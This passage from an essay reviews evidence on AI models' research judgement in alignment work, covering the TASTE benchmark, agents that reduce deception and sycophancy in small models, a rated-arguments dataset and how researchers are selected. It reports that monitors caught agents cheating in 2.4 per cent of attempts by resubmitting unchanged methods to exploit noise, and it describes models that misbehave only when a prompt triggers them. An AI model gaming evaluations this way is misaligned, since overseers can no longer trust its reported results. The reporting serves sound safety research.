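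Some of the models' errors came from misunderstanding the task. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models often judged by this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. That is worse than guessing, so the model seems to have been applying a different standard to those pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three more pairs.

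Each model also worked alone, whereas the researchers whose preferences served as the correct answers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Examples of researchers' judgements helped some models, but the models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. That could raise a model's score without improving its judgement of unfamiliar ideas.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE even though they were among the strongest models at general tasks. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, by contrast, better general models designed better experiments. The difference could mean that judging safety proposals is a separate ability, but each model's TASTE score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. More capable models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have come out since, but nobody seems to have published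 their TASTE scores.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

Models that did poorly on TASTE can still do useful alignment research when they have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user).

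Five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw each other's results. Each attempt could train the small model for about half an hour on one processor. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of these improvements across three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were rejected.

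The agents reduced all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement appeared for almost every problem in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then had each idea carried out with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

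This is a striking result for the agents as a research system, but it is weak evidence about whose ideas were better. The researchers could not try an idea, see how it failed and revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts at each problem, compared with about four human ideas. Suppose every idea, human or AI, came from the same range of quality, and nobody learned from earlier attempts. The agents would have the best idea for a given problem about 97 per cent of the time (150 ÷ 154.3). They would win on all seven problems about 82 per cent of the time, despite having no better taste than the researchers.

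Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a laboratory may care more about the final outcome than about where the better first idea came from.

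### Does it help to start from a human idea?

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point and 30 times without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The agents did about equally well with and without an idea. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

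A good first idea may matter little when agents can test dozens of others and see the scores, but it would matter more if each attempt took six months. Both groups also began by reading the same published research, most of it written by people, so the experiment does not show that agents can do without human ideas.

The agents improved without exploring widely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work. Performance kept rising while the variety of methods stayed about the same or fell slightly. Two further agents, which had to propose ideas that another model rated as novel, did as well or better on the benchmarks, but in the longer conversations the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

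Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would bring a higher score. An agent that does this understands noise well enough to exploit it, so a laboratory could not assume that better statistical judgement would make the agent's reports more trustworthy.

The people running the study had already made the most important strategic choices: which problems mattered, which benchmarks measured them and which other abilities the models must keep. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the success of the full system depended partly on people choosing a varied set of measures.

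AI models appear to be much worse at making that choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. This is one organisation's opinion about what it needs, but the test used much more recent models than most of these studies did, and it covered the step that Chen and colleagues left to people.

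### Judging arguments instead of projects

Conceptual questions, such as whether a definition captures what people mean when they call a model honest, have no benchmark. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree on whether an argument about such a question is good even if they can't agree on the answer.

The dataset pairs short texts that defend a position with criticisms of it. Raters score each criticism on several qualities, including how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. They also give it an overall score from 0 to 1.

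One text contains an argument meant to derive what someone ought to do from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Raters scored this criticism close to zero, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism, which raters scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", because accepting it means accepting whatever she thinks people ought to do.

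To test their agreement, four to six raters scored the same 52 criticisms, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. On a measure that combines the different ratings, individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Raters could agree that a criticism was strong even when they disagreed about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how convincing a thought experiment was.

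This is some of the best evidence that experts can reach a common judgement on work that experiments can't check. The raters spent about nine minutes discussing each criticism, far more time than Baig and colleagues' researchers had, and the passages were much shorter than a research proposal. But the raters knew each other's work and influenced each other's final scores, so a separate group might have settled on different scores. Emery Cooper alone rated nearly every criticism in the dataset, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely it agrees with one person.

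*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 criticisms of 560 texts, which makes up 60 per cent of a broader score. According to Epoch AI, a model's result on the dataset is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

Another 20 per cent of the index measures consistency. For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The last 20 per cent comes from multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. These tests have clearer answers but cover less of what we mean by judgement, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still hold mistaken views.

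Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal model would score about 85 on the arguments, which gives a maximum for the whole index of

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest in August 2026, at 73.6. But it scored near chance on TASTE. Rating an isolated argument may require less knowledge than TASTE does of how an experiment would turn out, or of which problems a field needs to solve. The TASTE result is also so uncertain that the contrast could be partly luck.

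Other organisations use the dataset to assess new models. METR (2026) used it as one of five tasks to estimate how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. According to Newsroom America, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's later tests.

### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

Tests of tactical taste in alignment can also use decisions that researchers have already made. In an informal 2026 experiment, seven AI models read only the main findings of four recent safety papers and proposed follow-up experiments. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which proposals matched the follow-ups in the papers. It could have favoured its own proposals, though they did not score especially high. Good follow-ups matter because an exciting first result often has a dull explanation, which a careful researcher tries to rule out.

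With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight missing findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. Results varied more between papers than between models. Fable 5, one of the most capable models tested, did no better than some weaker ones.

The five findings that every model missed in the hardest paper were about inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour while explicitly asking for that behaviour, so that it is less likely to behave badly when nobody asks. The paper's main finding was that some models appear well behaved until a prompt resembles their harmful training data. Connecting this to inoculation prompting required knowledge of a different line of research. Even when shown one finding about inoculation prompting, the models recovered few of the others.

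The models may still have proposed good experiments. In one of their alternatives, a tester who has not seen the training data tries to discover what triggers the bad behaviour. This seems sensible to study, but it received no credit because the paper did not include it. The scoring has the same weakness as *IdeaTaste*, since it treats what researchers happened to do as the correct choice.

Allowing 64 proposals also means this tests coverage more than choice. A model could recover six of a paper's experiments while most of its other proposals were poor, and a researcher would still have to decide which ones to run. In a stricter test, each model would choose its best five proposals, and researchers would run those experiments and measure how much the results changed people's confidence in the main finding.

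### How people get into alignment research

Employers and training programmes have to choose people long before any of these measures are good enough to rely on, and so do researchers recruiting experts for a study. Baig and colleagues selected researchers for their experience, while Chen and colleagues required at least a year in the field and a relevant paper. These requirements are reasonable, but they don't show that a person chooses problems well.

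Some mentors give applicants a small research project. Neel Nanda, for example, has asked applicants to his MATS stream to spend up to about 20 hours on an interpretability problem they choose and write up the results. He looks for an interesting question, clear writing and scepticism about one's own findings, as well as technical ability. This covers more of research than a coding test does, because applicants have to decide what to study and when to give up on an approach.

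The task is still a limited test of strategic taste. A problem that suits 20 hours of work may be a poor choice for two years, and the result also depends on coding skill, previous knowledge and luck. Applicants may also learn what a mentor likes from the mentor's published advice, which could show a willingness to learn but would make agreement with the mentor weaker evidence of their own taste.

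Fellowships provide a longer trial. Baig and colleagues explain that in the Anthropic programme that supplied the starting material for TASTE, full-time researchers pitch four-month projects for one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. A supervisor can see how a fellow responds when an experiment fails, which an interview can't show. But because someone else proposed the project, the fellow may have little chance to show whether they can find a good one. This may be one reason some organisations that MATS Research interviewed found three months too short to identify independent researchers.

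The evidence on selection for ordinary jobs is much better. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies across many occupations and estimated that later performance correlates at 0.33 with work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, and at 0.42 with structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same questions. If a research task also had a correlation of 0.33 with later research quality, and a programme admitted the top 5 per cent of applicants by score, those admitted would later average about 0.7 standard deviations above the applicant mean in research quality, better than roughly three-quarters of applicants. The task would be worth using, even though many individual decisions would be wrong.

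No one yet knows whether such tasks predict good alignment research. As with the GRE, any link would look much weaker among the people a programme admitted. In this example, the programme would need to follow about 470 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link.

Following rejected applicants as well would help, since some enter the field anyway. But admission brings mentors, contacts and computing time, so a difference between the two groups could come from the programme rather than the applicants' ability. A programme could choose at random among applicants just below its usual standard, then compare those who got in with those who did not to measure how much it had helped people of similar promise. It could also check whether the original scores predicted success within each group, although for now success would have to be measured by papers, citations or the opinions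 of other researchers.
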